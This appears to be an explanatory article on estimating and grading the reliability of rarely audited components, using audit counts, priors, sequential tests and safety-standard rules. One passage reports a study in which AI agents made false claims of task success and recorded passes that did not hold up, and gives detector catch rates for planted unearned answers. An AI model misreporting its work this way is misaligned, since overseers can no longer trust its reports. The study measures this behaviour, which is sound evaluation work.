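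A judge that approves everything gives a score of 100% whatever the truth is, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the judge's error rates to correct its raw score. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), this correction becomes unstable with a weak judge because the variance grows as 1/J², where J is the share of correct responses the judge accepts plus the share of incorrect ones it rejects, minus 1. The variance grows by a factor of 1.6 for the judge above, whose J is 0.78, and would grow by a factor of 25 if J were 0.2. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most existing pipelines still either treat the judge's output as the truth or rely on rough fixes.

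Asking the same judge to rate an item again adds little evidence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item from each of several models on the VerifyBench benchmark. Because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, the ten ratings provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

Grading scripts can also go wrong. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined five AI agents on 108 professional tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. When they re-ran the benchmark's own grading code on the saved outputs, between two and nine of each agent's recorded passes failed. They also looked for answers with no traceable computation behind them, false claims of success, and results that changed when an agent repeated the task. On the 50 tasks that every agent repeated,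 only 19 of 84 recorded passes cleared all four checks. The other 65 answers were not necessarily wrong, since an unstable result or an untraceable answer was enough to reject a pass.

Sediqin and colleagues' test of their own detector is more useful for calculating sample sizes. They planted correct answers that the agent had not earned in runs the detector had already cleared. The detector caught 36 of 38 when no code had produced the answer, but only 2 of 45 when the agent's code had written it. The 299 audits would become 315 at the first catch rate and about 6,700 at the second, a difference that a single average miss rate would hide. The researchers also cite earlier work on agents' false claims of success, in which no automated judge scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

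The redaction tool's operator cannot learn the auditors' miss rate from 12 clean audits, because there may have been no failures to miss. Measuring it requires planting documents with known leaks, which should include scans, tables and unusual names as well as obvious cases. Even if the auditors caught all 20 planted leaks, they might still miss up to 14% of similar leaks, at 95% confidence.

### Stopping when the record looks good

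Some schemes restart the count after each failure and award the grade after 299 successes in a row. Any component that can succeed 299 times in a row will eventually pass. A component that fails 1% of the time passes after about 1,900 audits on average, and one that fails 2% of the time passes after about 21,000. This hardly matters at five audits a month, but at 1,000 audits a day the component that fails 2% of the time would get an undeserved grade in about three weeks on average.

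Restarting is reasonable after a real repair. But if the repairs change nothing, each version is another attempt at the same test. A tool that stays at a 1% failure rate has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The operator should keep failed attempts on record and count them when deciding how much weight to give a pass.

Checking the bound after every audit causes the same problem, but less noticeably. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a team that watches a reliability dashboard and ships when the number looks good enough. This is *optional stopping*, and with an ordinary confidence interval, each additional check raises the chance of a false grade.

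A *sequential test* accounts for repeated looks at the data. Abraham Wald's classic version compares two failure rates fixed in advance and stops when the evidence for one is strong enough. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses *e-processes* instead, because its hypotheses change with the data. An e-process works like a series of bets against the claim that the component is bad. If the claim is true, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. The operator can therefore look after every audit and award the grade once the stake has grown twentyfold.

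For the 1% grade, the operator could bet that the tool fails only 0.1% of the time. Each success multiplies the stake by 0.999/0.99, and each failure divides it by ten. The tool then qualifies for the grade after 332 clean audits, or after 587 with one failure. The fixed tests required 299 and 473, so being able to stop at any time requires 33 more audits in the first case and 114 in the second. Betting that the tool never fails brings the minimum back to 299, but a single failure then permanently reduces the stake to zero.

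A *confidence sequence* gives a range for the failure probability after every audit, with a 95% chance that all the ranges contain the true value. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to a 95% chance that the range contains the true value when auditing stops, under any stopping rule. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) builds a simple confidence sequence by dividing the permitted 5% error among all possible audits, giving audit n a share δₙ = 6(0.05)/(π²n²). After audit n, the range extends √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)) on either side of the observed failure rate.

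This construction is a poor choice for rare failures. It allows for outcomes as variable as coin tosses, so it takes about 139,000 clean audits to bring the upper limit down to 1%. An operator monitoring a rarely used tool should use the betting method, or a confidence sequence built from it.

Neither method removes the problem of clustered successes. The certificate in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* remains valid under any dependence that doesn't raise the chance of success on the next audit above the level under test, so it holds when a shock causes a cluster of failures. In Salako and Zhao's model, however, a success makes the next success more likely, so a bad tool could pass more often than the certificate allows.

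### Failures without a type

A correct count of failures may still leave out something the assessor needs. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned action or intervenes. In their model, each decision is correct, a false alarm or a missed hazard. Their made-up log of 50,000 decisions includes two false alarms and two missed hazards, which a coarser log would record only as four failures.

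They apply conservative Bayesian inference with and without the types. In their main scenario, the assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor makes at most about one error in 9 billion decisions. If the monitor makes no errors, all the analyses require the same number of successes for 95% confidence, because there are no types to miss.

The analyses give different results after one failure. If the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who ignores the type of failure needs roughly 10 billion more successes to return to 95% confidence. An assessor who takes the type into account, and assumes that neither type can be arbitrarily rare, needs about 10 trillion more. If that assessor instead sets a minimum only for the total failure probability, confidence drops to zero and no number of successes can restore it. This is because a good monitor might then almost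 never make that type of error, so even one is strong evidence that the monitor is bad.

An assessor can therefore reach an optimistic conclusion from an untyped log even with the most pessimistic prior, because the guarantee covers only the data and model the assessor uses. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to repeat the typed analysis for every possible division of the failures into false alarms and missed hazards, and keep the lowest confidence. With two failures, the assessor would analyze three cases, with zero, one or two missed hazards.

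The sizes of these gaps depend on worst-case priors and on targets that Salako and Muhammad call illustrative. The minimums of 299 and 473 audits use no prior, so the type of failure does not affect them if the grade covers all failures together. It does matter if the grade covers only one type. If the redaction tool's single failure in 299 audits was to black out a harmless date, the record contains no leaks and supports the 1% grade for leaks. If the log records only "one failure", the operator has to assume it was a leak and plan for 473 audits.

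### What an audit record must contain

Kaur points out that an observed harm rate depends on how testers sample, prompt and score, as well as on the model. A count of audits is usable only if the record is detailed enough to check each of these.

| Field | What to store | Why the count depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact version and settings of the component | Audits of an old version may not describe the current one |
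| Conditions | The input, its type, the date and the customer or batch | Reveals groups of similar audits and shows which uses the grade covers |
| Sampling rule | Each use's chance of selection, and the rule for stopping | Shows whether the sample favours easy cases and whether repeated looks inflated the grade |
| Auditor | Who or what judged the result, on what basis, and with what measured error rates | Allows a correction for missed failures and false alarms |
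| Failure type | For the redaction tool, a leak or a needless redaction | Shows which failures count against the grade |

Staff who audit whatever looks suspicious can easily neglect the sampling rule. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) shows that a confidence sequence can remain valid when the choice of what to audit depends on earlier results. But its method requires the probability of each case being selected for audit, which nobody can reconstruct later from a list of successes and failures.

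The basis of the judgement matters most when the component changes what happens next. Salako and Muhammad note that if a vehicle's monitor brakes and no accident follows, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. An auditor has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and should record the verdict as a reconstruction.

Keeping the input lets someone judge the case again if the auditor turns out to be unreliable. The redaction tool's inputs contain the names and account numbers it is meant to remove, so the operator must also protect the audit record from leaks.

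## The case for a neutral default

A short audit record usually means that people seldom use a component or seldom check it, and neither is a fault in the component. The redaction tool's 12 clean audits are, if anything, mild evidence in its favour, because a reliable tool is more likely than an unreliable one to pass all 12. An operator who marks the tool down for having 12 audits instead of 299 is penalising it for low traffic and a small audit budget.

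A low default grade can also limit how many audits a component gets. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) proposes a trust scheme for the tools that AI agents use to run mobile networks, in which an agent can filter out tools below a chosen level of trust. A tool that every agent filters out is never used, so it is never audited and cannot earn a better grade. If a low default only halved the redaction tool's calls, the 287 clean audits it still needs would take almost ten years instead of almost five.

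Records can stay empty even without a bad default score. In *Anduin* (2026), a reputation system for a marketplace where AI agents buy services, a new provider has no rating until at least one "co-user" (roughly, a buyer who has paid some of the same providers) adopts it. A bad default score would give every buyer a reason to wait for someone else to try the provider first.

This argument assumes that agents can use another component instead. If the platform has only one redaction tool, agents send it every document that needs redacting, whatever its score. A penalty that triggers extra checks would then add evidence to the tool's record.

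There is also a statistical argument. Suppose that comparable components have an average failure probability of m, with variance σ² among them. If an operator picks one at random and guesses g for its failure probability, the expected squared error is

σ² + (g − m)²

which is smallest when g equals m. If comparable tools fail in 2% of uses on average, an operator who writes down 10% "to be safe" is 8 points too high on average. Squared error treats a guess that is too low as no worse than one that is too high, though, and an operator may care far more about a leak than about a needless check. The argument also requires that rarely used components fail about as often as the ones behind the average, which is a factual question.

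### Three meanings of neutral

People use "neutral" to mean the midpoint of the scale, the average of comparable components, or leaving a component out of the system's total. These choices give very different results.

The midpoint is the easiest default to apply because it needs no data. But the midpoint of a failure probability scale is 50%, and nobody would install a redaction tool that leaked half the documents. Jøsang points out in *Subjective Logic* (2013) that a probability of 0.5 is "quite informative, and very different from ignorance", because it means success and failure are equally likely.

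People also disagree about which starting value is neutral. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed that compares people's trust in an AI system with the system's estimated trustworthiness, starts at 0.5 for tasks of medium importance, 0.65 for the least critical and 0.35 for the most critical. Changing the starting value with the stakes mixes an estimate of reliability with a judgement about how bad a failure would be. A tool does not fail more often because its task matters more, though caution may still be sensible when the stakes are high.

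The squared-error argument supports only one of the three options, the average of comparable components. Computing that average requires data, and someone must decide which components are comparable. For example, if redaction tools fail 2% of the time and text-processing tools in general fail 0.5% of the time, an operator grading a rarely observed redaction tool could use either rate as the default.

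An operator who leaves ungraded components out of a system's average failure probability implicitly assumes that they fail as often, on average, as the graded ones. Suppose a system has k graded components with an average failure probability of G, and j ungraded ones whose true average is H. The operator reports G, but the average for the whole system is (kG + jH)/(k + j), which equals G only if H equals G. For example, if nine graded tools average 0.5% and an ungraded tenth fails 5% of the time, the reported average is 0.5% and the true one is 0.95%.

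An operator who instead adds up expected failures per month and leaves out the redaction tool implicitly assumes that it never fails. Weighting each tool by its use makes the omission look harmless, because the redaction tool handles only 50 of the platform's 1,000,000 monthly requests. Even if it leaked every document, the platform's failure rate would rise by only 0.005 percentage points. Chung and Badhe's rule against averaging an undetermined rating with a number avoids a false score for the component, but an average of the remaining ratings still needs a note of how many are missing.

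### How the choice of prior changes the estimate

An operator who wants a number for the redaction tool must combine its record with a prior. The usual formula treats the prior as a set of imaginary audits. If the prior has an average failure probability of a and is worth w observations, then after n audits with f failures the estimated failure probability is

(f + wa)/(n + w)

More than one prior could be called neutral. One is the uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. It is equivalent to two imaginary audits, one success and one failure.

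| Prior | Estimate before any audits | Estimate after 12 clean audits | Probability that the tool meets the 1% limit, after 12 clean audits | Clean audits needed for an estimate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, worth 10 observations | 50% | 23% | 2 in a million | 490 |
| Uniform, worth 2 observations | 50% | 7% | 12% | 98 |
| Average of 1%, worth 100 observations | 1% | 0.9% | 67% | none |

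The midpoint prior and the uniform prior both start at 50%. They differ only in how many observations they count as, and that difference alone accounts for the gap between 23% and 7%. A default therefore needs a weight as well as a starting value, and publishing only the starting value leaves it incompletely specified.

With the prior that averages 1%, the 12 real audits only raise the probability that the tool meets the limit from 63% to 67%, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the 100 imaginary audits. That may be reasonable if the operator has good records of similar tools. But the operator wants a grade with 95% confidence, and the estimate of 0.9% still leaves a one-in-three chance that the tool exceeds the limit.

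The uniform prior also involves a choice, because it depends on how someone lists the possible outcomes. Jøsang's *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* relies on the *principle of insufficient reason*, which divides uncommitted belief equally among the possible states. With two outcomes, success and failure, each gets half. If the operator's log instead distinguishes correct redactions, leaks and needless redactions, each gets a third, and the tool starts with a 67% chance of failure. After 12 successes, with one imaginary observation per outcome, the estimated chance of failure is 13% with three outcomes and 7% with two, even though the tool is the same.

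### A memory system that starts at the midpoint

*Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes a production system that uses a midpoint prior. Teams at the software company SAP use AI agents to write code, and the system turns lessons from that work into "memories", which are short questions and answers for later agents. By 22 July 2026, it had produced 1,144 memories from 900 contributions.

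Each memory has a trust score from 0 to 10. A working example earns 2 points, a list of caveats 1 and recency 1. Votes from agents are worth up to 4 points and votes from people up to 2. The system multiplies each of these maximums by

B = (vR + mC)/(v + m)

where v is the number of votes, R is the share of upvotes, C is 0.5 and m is the prior's weight, which is 10 for agents' votes and 3 for people's. This is the same formula as for the redaction tool, applied to successes. A memory with 12 agent upvotes and no downvotes has a B of 77%, which matches the 23% failure estimate for the midpoint prior.

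The prior keeps a few early votes from producing an extreme score. In one of Dhanyamraju and Raghav's examples, a new memory that includes an example and caveats starts at 7.0, and three agent upvotes plus one human upvote raise it only to 7.71.

The feedback part of the score starts in the middle of its range, but the total often doesn't. The first 4 points are for format and freshness, which a wrong answer can have as easily as a right one. A well-formatted memory less than 30 days old scores above 4.0 even if every vote goes against it. A new memory with neither an example nor caveats starts at exactly 4.0, so a well-formatted answer that everyone has rejected can outscore a plain one that nobody has tried. Dhanyamraju and Raghav acknowledge that agents may receive incorrect memories before enough downvotes accumulate. They have not yet calibrated the score against success on coding tasks.

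### A network scheme that starts at full trust

Sharma and colleagues at the telecoms company Ericsson start every tool at 100 out of 100 and subtract penalties. A tool loses points when its recommendations drift from an approved baseline, when it touches equipment outside its remit, when network performance drops after its actions, when its recommendations are inconsistent, or when monitoring detects an anomaly. In their running example, a drift penalty of 60 with a weight of 0.3 lowers a tool's score from 100 to 82. The score recovers as penalties decay over time.

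A starting score of 100 isn't neutral in any of the three senses, though one can defend it as a presumption of innocence, since every lost point has a cause that an operator can look up. It is the top of the scale, it is higher than the average of any group in which one tool has lost a point, and the scheme counts it as a real score. It corresponds to a prior average of 0% failures, which clean audits cannot improve, so a tool that nobody has ever called gets the same 100 as one with 10,000 clean uses.

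Sharma and colleagues partly compensate for an untried tool's perfect score by giving each tool a separate status, which determines what it may do. Every new tool starts as "Learning", under enhanced monitoring, and only later becomes "Trusted". An operator who looks only at the score would miss that an untried tool is still on probation.

By default, a tool becomes Trusted after seven days if it has shown fewer than two anomalies, however little it has been used. This breaks the loop in which a tool goes unused because it has no record, but it also promotes tools that nobody has learned anything about. The redaction tool gets about 12 uses a week, of which staff audit one or two. If the operator adopted the default and relied on those audits alone, a tool that failed every time would have about a two-in-three chance of promotion, unless the operator had classed a single leak as critical.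 Continuous automatic monitoring, which the proposal assumes, would catch more. Sharma and colleagues have tested the scheme only in simulation and call its formulas and thresholds illustrative.

### Reporting the estimate and the uncertainty separately

Subjective logic, which Jøsang developed in the late 1990s, deals with the main weakness of a neutral score, which is that a single number cannot show how much evidence supports it. The method describes each component with an *opinion* that has four parts: belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u, and a *base rate* a, the probability of success that someone assumes before seeing evidence. With r successes, s failures and a prior weight of W,

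b = r/(r + s + W), d = s/(r + s + W), u = W/(r + s + W)

so the first three parts add up to 1. The estimated probability of success is b + au. With no audits, u is 1 and the estimate is simply the base rate. As audits accumulate, u shrinks and the base rate matters less. Jøsang (2016), in *Subjective Logic*, defines u as "vacuity of evidence".

The invented components below use a base rate of 0.5 and a prior weight of 2, which *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) gives as the common choices for yes-or-no claims.

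| Component | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tool, no audits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Tool with 500 failures in 1,000 audits | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 | 50% |
| Redaction tool, 12 clean audits | 0.857 | 0 | 0.143 | 92.9% |
| Tool with 80 failures in 1,000 audits | 0.918 | 0.080 | 0.002 | 91.9% |

The new tool and the one that fails half the time have the same estimate, but the uncertainty column distinguishes them. An opinion is another way of writing a Beta distribution, the standard curve for an unknown probability, so the estimates themselves are not new. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) had already applied this distribution to online commerce. With these settings, the opinion for the redaction tool gives the same 7% failure estimate as the uniform prior.

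The redaction tool's uncertainty of 0.143 depends only on the number of audits and the prior weight, so 12 failures in 12 audits would give the same figure. It is neither the chance that the tool is bad nor a confidence bound.

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) use opinions to assess an object detector for self-driving cars, with a separate record for each combination of weather and light. Their test images contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The observed success rate is 0%, but the opinion gives an estimate of 33% and an uncertainty of 0.67. Herd and colleagues treat the high uncertainty as a signal to collect more images of that situation. Defenders of a neutral default would like operators to respond to a short record in the same way, by testing the component instead of marking it down.

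Herd and colleagues also varied the base rate. For people in fog at dawn or dusk, where the detector found 5 out of 22, base rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 gave estimated detection rates of 21.7%, 25.0% and 28.3%. They consider this dependence on the base rate desirable because an assessor with scarce data then has to rely on an explicit assumption. A few percentage points make little difference for a detector that plainly performs badly in fog, but they can change the grade when the limit is 1%. For the redaction tool, the same three base rates give estimated failure probabilities of 13%, 7% and 1.4%.

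An explicit base rate is useful only if someone has thought about its value. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) also notes that people often set it to 0.5 for yes-or-no claims. A reader who finds 0.5 in a safety argument can't tell whether an engineer judged the odds to be even or kept the default.

### When an unknown component outranks a known one

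In the table above, the redaction tool has a lower estimated failure probability than the tool with 80 failures in 1,000 audits. Critics object that this ranks a barely tested component above a mediocre but thoroughly tested one. The 95% upper bound on failure probability is 22% for the redaction tool and just under 10% for the thoroughly tested tool.

Jøsang's ordering rule puts the opinion with the higher estimate first and uses uncertainty only to break ties, so the smallest difference in the estimates outweighs any amount of uncertainty. He bases the tie-break on Daniel Ellsberg's choice between bets. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Red and black each have an estimated chance of one in three, but most people would rather bet on red, whose chance they know. This example shows that people dislike uncertainty when the estimates are equal,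 but not that they would ignore it when the estimates differ slightly. Scoring each component by its lower confidence bound would count uncertainty in every comparison.

The ranking also depends on the prior. If both tools get the uniform prior, the redaction tool overtakes the tested tool at its 11th clean audit. With the midpoint prior weighted as 10 observations, it would need 50 clean audits, and with the prior that averages 1%, it would be ahead before its first audit.

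Defenders reply that the ranking is correct if the estimates are. Under the uniform prior, the operator should expect about 71 failures if the redaction tool handles 1,000 documents and 81 if the tested tool does. If all failures are equally harmful, uncertainty about the rate is no reason to choose the tool with more expected failures. Using the redaction tool also produces audits that may show it to be excellent or terrible, while another 1,000 audits of the tested tool would probably confirm the existing estimate. The operator can also rank the redaction tool first and still have a person check every document until the uncertainty falls.

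This reply needs estimates based on real data. The 7% figure mostly reflects the uniform prior, which isn't based on how actual redaction tools perform, so a one-point lead over the tested tool means very little. An average from comparable tools would give the defenders a much stronger case.

The reply also depends on how bad different numbers of failures would be. If the operator most wants a month without any failure, uncertainty favours the redaction tool. Under the uniform prior, it has a 21% chance of getting through 50 documents without a failure, compared with 1.6% for the tested tool, because the redaction tool might be very good. If the operator mainly fears a month with more than ten failures, the tested tool is the better choice, because the redaction tool has a 6% chance of such a month, about 25 times the tested tool's chance.

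## The case for treating an ungraded component as risky

An operator who fears one very bad month more than a slightly worse average has a reason to reject the neutral default. Safety engineering addresses this fear by requiring whoever claims that a component is safe to support the claim, and by giving unsupported claims no credit. The operator in the invented example must therefore show that the redaction tool rarely leaks names, even if nobody has shown that it does leak them. The tool's 12 clean audits still allow a failure probability as high as 22%.

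The rule gives the work to the operator, who can pay for more audits or ask the vendor for records. The customers whose names are in the documents will learn of a mistake only after a leak. A leak also costs far more than an unnecessary check. Suppose that a second check costs $5 per document and catches every leak, and that a leak costs $5,000. Checking then pays for itself if the tool fails more than once in 1,000 uses, and 12 audits can't show that it fails less often than that. If the tool turns out to be excellent, the operator has wasted $250 a month, which would take 20 months to add up to the cost of one leak.

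### Levels that a component has to earn

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, applies this rule through its safety integrity levels. Each level limits how often a safety function may fail, and engineers must produce evidence before they claim a level. For rarely used functions, the limits are per use, and the strictest is one failure in 10,000 uses. For functions in constant use, the limits are hourly. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) gives them as roughly one failure in 100,000 hours at level 1 and one in 100 million at level 4. The standard has no level for a component that is probably safe but lacks the required evidence. The redaction tool's record is too short to support even the level 1 limit of one failure in 10 uses.

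Some standards are even stricter about software. Lohn quotes an American military standard, MIL-STD-882E, under which the failure probability of a software function "cannot be based on historical data", so even a long record without failures would not establish it. He also warns against treating the levels as nothing more than tolerable failure rates, because the standards also govern how people design and build a system.

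Lohn compared these limits with the best image classifiers of 2020, which failed on more than one image in 100. A classifier that handles ten images a second would have to be right 99.999997% of the time to fail no more than once in 1,000 hours, one of the most lenient limits in aviation. The 2020 error rates are out of date, but the arithmetic still applies to any component that makes many decisions an hour.

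### What "proven in use" requires

A component that nobody developed or assessed under IEC 61508 can still qualify if its users show that it is "proven in use". The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), guidance from an industry group, calls the requirements "very demanding". At a minimum, the user needs:

- a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones
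- a way to judge from those data whether the device suits the intended use
- evidence that the application is clearly comparable
- a record of the hours in use
- evidence about the manufacturer's management, quality control and configuration control
- records of firmware revisions
- proof that someone regularly updates and reviews the data.

The user can pay a supplier to do the assessment but remains responsible. Omron, which makes industrial automation equipment, cites the standard's requirement that a claimed failure rate have a sufficient statistical basis. If the conditions of use have changed, engineers must also show by analysis and testing that hidden design faults are unlikely enough.

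Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, apply this test to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. They estimate that if someone had made the argument the day before the first incident, the machines would have run for about 50,000 hours without a failure. Level 1 requires 300,000 hours, by the rule of three for one failure in 100,000 hours. Their estimate is generous because it counts each treatment as an hour of operation, assuming 20 patients per machine per day.

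The same figures show how safe the Therac-25 would have looked under a neutral default. With a uniform prior, 50,000 treatments without an incident give an estimated failure probability of one in 50,000. The 95% upper bound is three in 50,000, or six in 100,000, which matches the six incidents recorded in about 100,000 treatments up to January 1987. The closeness of the match is luck, since Schäbe and Braband had to guess how heavily hospitals used the machines. But the estimate would have made the Therac-25 look about three times as safe as it proved to be, while the upper bound would not have overstated its safety.

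Schäbe and Braband's other example is the guidance software that engineers carried over from the Ariane 4 rocket to Ariane 5. The engineers cut back on testing because they regarded the software as proven in use. On the first Ariane 5 flight, in 1996, the rocket's greater horizontal acceleration crashed the software. Schäbe and Braband conclude that the Ariane 4 record was also far too short for any safety integrity level, even assuming that the software worked without error on all 116 missions that Ariane 4 flew between 1988 and 2003, at about an hour each.

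Engineers don't always hold to the principle. For the two highest levels, the European railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation, along with safety analysis and detailed documentation. By the rule of three, a million hours without a failure support an upper limit of three failures per million hours, about 30 times the rate allowed at level 3. The rules for software in IEC 61508 are also unsettled. In 2015 Schäbe and Braband described its annex on software reliability as controversial and under revision. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, a catalogue entry for the third edition, lists new wording and examples for the annex, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

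### A quality level for parts without evidence

HRD5, a British telecoms handbook for predicting how often electronic parts fail, has a separate level for parts with no evidence of reliability. PTC, which sells reliability software, lists the four levels. Level 3 means "fully assessed reliability". Level 2 parts have sufficient evidence of quality and reliability, and level 1 parts have some evidence, usually from the vendor. Level 0 is for parts that a buyer chose on commercial grounds alone, "with no evidence of reliability".

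Level 0 describes what the buyer knows, so an excellent part from a supplier who publishes nothing belongs there. But many prediction models use the level to calculate a part's predicted reliability, according to PTC's *Quality Levels*. Two identical parts can then have different predictions because one supplier kept better records, which again treats missing results like bad ones.

### Conservative Bayesian inference, step by step

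Conservative Bayesian inference quantifies how much credit a component deserves. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) observe that an assessor can seldom justify a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, but can more often justify a single statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than" some figure. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim being assessed and reports the resulting confidence.

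In the invented example, suppose that the operator is 80% sure, before any audits, that the redaction tool's failure probability is at most 0.0001. The operator wants to claim that it is at most 0.001, which is ten times stricter than the 1% grade. A pessimist who accepts the 80% but nothing more would build the prior like this:

1. The 80% has to go somewhere between 0 and 0.0001. The pessimist puts all of it at 0.0001, because within that range a tool at 0.0001 is the least likely to pass its audits, so a clean record helps it least.
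2. The other 20% can go anywhere above 0.0001. The pessimist puts none of it between 0.0001 and 0.001, where the claim would still be true.
3. The pessimist therefore puts the 20% just above 0.001. A tool that barely misses the limit is harder to expose than one that fails half the time.

The worst-case prior thus has only two points. After n clean audits, Bayes' theorem gives the confidence in the claim as

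0.8(0.9999)^n / [0.8(0.9999)^n + 0.2(0.999)^n]

With no audits, confidence is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Each clean audit multiplies the odds by 0.9999/0.999, which is about 1.0009. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the odds must grow 4.75 times. That takes ln(4.75)/ln(0.9999/0.999) = 1,730.3 audits, which rounds up to 1,731.

The zero-failure formula, which uses no prior, requires 2,995. The two totals are not directly comparable, because only the total of 1,731 gives a 95% probability that this particular tool is within the limit, provided the 80% was sound.

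The next table compares the worst case with a prior that looks more natural. This prior also puts 80% of its weight on a failure probability of 0.0001, but spreads the other 20% evenly over every failure probability from 0.0001 to 1.

| Clean audits | Confidence, worst case | Confidence, 20% spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 12 | 80.2% | 98% |
| 299 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.99% |
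| 1,731 | 95% | over 99.99% |

The even spread assumes that a bad tool is probably terrible, although it looks noncommittal. Twelve clean audits make a terrible tool very unlikely, so confidence rises to 98%, but they do almost nothing to rule out a tool that fails in 0.11% of uses. The operator has no evidence about which kind of bad tool to expect, so the extra 18 points of confidence come entirely from choosing the even spread.

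### Credit for what can be defended

This method treats an ungraded component as risky without assuming that it will fail. Before the redaction tool's first audit, the method already assigns 80% confidence to the 0.001 claim, because the operator could defend that much. A single success would disprove an assumption that the tool always fails. The assessor believes the 80% statement, and the worst-case prior, which allows only two possible failure probabilities, is a cautious way to interpret it. Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that this prior isn't what the assessor believes.

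A simpler version is to score each component by the lower confidence bound on its success rate, which would rank the redaction tool below the tool with 80 failures in 1,000 audits. *LiSA* (2026), a method for adapting an AI system's safety rules over time, scores its stored general rules this way.

Salako and Muhammad call the method's conservatism "relative, not absolute", because the worst prior for one claim can be too optimistic for another. Suppose the operator now wants to know the chance that the tool will process next month's 50 documents without a failure. Under the earlier prior, with 20% just above 0.001, that chance is almost 99% after 12 clean audits. But the worst prior for this new question puts the 20% at a failure rate of about 3.5%, which is high enough to make a failure likely next month but low enough for the tool to have passed 12 audits. The chance is then 88%, so an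 operator who reused the first prior to be safe would overestimate it by 11 points.

After a single failure, the pessimist moves the 80% from 0.0001 to the lowest failure probability that anyone considers possible, since a nearly perfect tool would hardly ever have produced the failure. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for a floor on that probability, which for a car might come from the rate of sudden tyre or engine failures. Without a floor, confidence falls to zero and stays there. If the redaction tool's floor is one failure in a million uses, a record with one failure must reach about 8,470 audits to restore 95% confidence in the 0.001 claim, compared with about 4,740 under the method without a prior. A strong belief in the tool, which reduces the number of audits needed while the record is clean, therefore increases it after a failure.

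### Where the 80% could come from

Everything so far depends on the prior confidence, and the number of audits is very sensitive to it.

| Prior confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.0001 | Clean audits for 95% confidence in at most 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 60% | 2,820 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| No prior (zero-failure formula) | 2,995 |

An operator who claimed 80% prior confidence when only 60% was justified would stop at 1,731 audits with a real confidence of 88%. If prior confidence is below about 56%, the conservative method requires more audits than the formula without a prior. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars. The RAND study's requirement of 275 million miles without a death falls to 69 million if the assessor starts 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, but rises to 476 million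 if the assessor starts only 10% confident.

If an assessor has no prior confidence they can defend, the conservative method can't support any claim. The worst-case prior then lies entirely just above the limit, and no clean record, however long, can move it. The same thing happens if the claim is stricter than the prior statement. The operator is 80% confident beforehand that the failure probability is at most 0.0001, so no amount of testing would support a claim of 0.00005. In either case, the operator would have to go back to the zero-failure formula.

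The operator needs a source to justify the 80% figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest finding what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of safety faults after long operation, then lowering that fraction to be cautious. This standard is demanding for the redaction tool. If 14 comparable tools, drawn at random, all had failure probabilities of at most 0.0001, the operator could say with 95% confidence that at least 80% of such tools meet that limit. But showing that one tool meets it takes 29,956 clean audits, or about 420,000 for all 14. A vendor with heavily used products might have such records, but the operator would still have to decide whether those products are similar enough to the redaction tool.

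Verification is the other main source. Salako and Muhammad mention detailed analysis of code for correctness, the quality of the development process and the expertise of the team. Verification works best for simple software. Zhao and colleagues point out that engineers have no way to prove a machine-learning system's design correct, and that a car's emergency-stop system may be simple enough to build without machine learning. By the same reasoning, the operator might defend 80% for a program that blanks out every string shaped like an account number, but that figure would be much harder to defend for a language model that identifies names.

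### Two scoring schemes for agent skills

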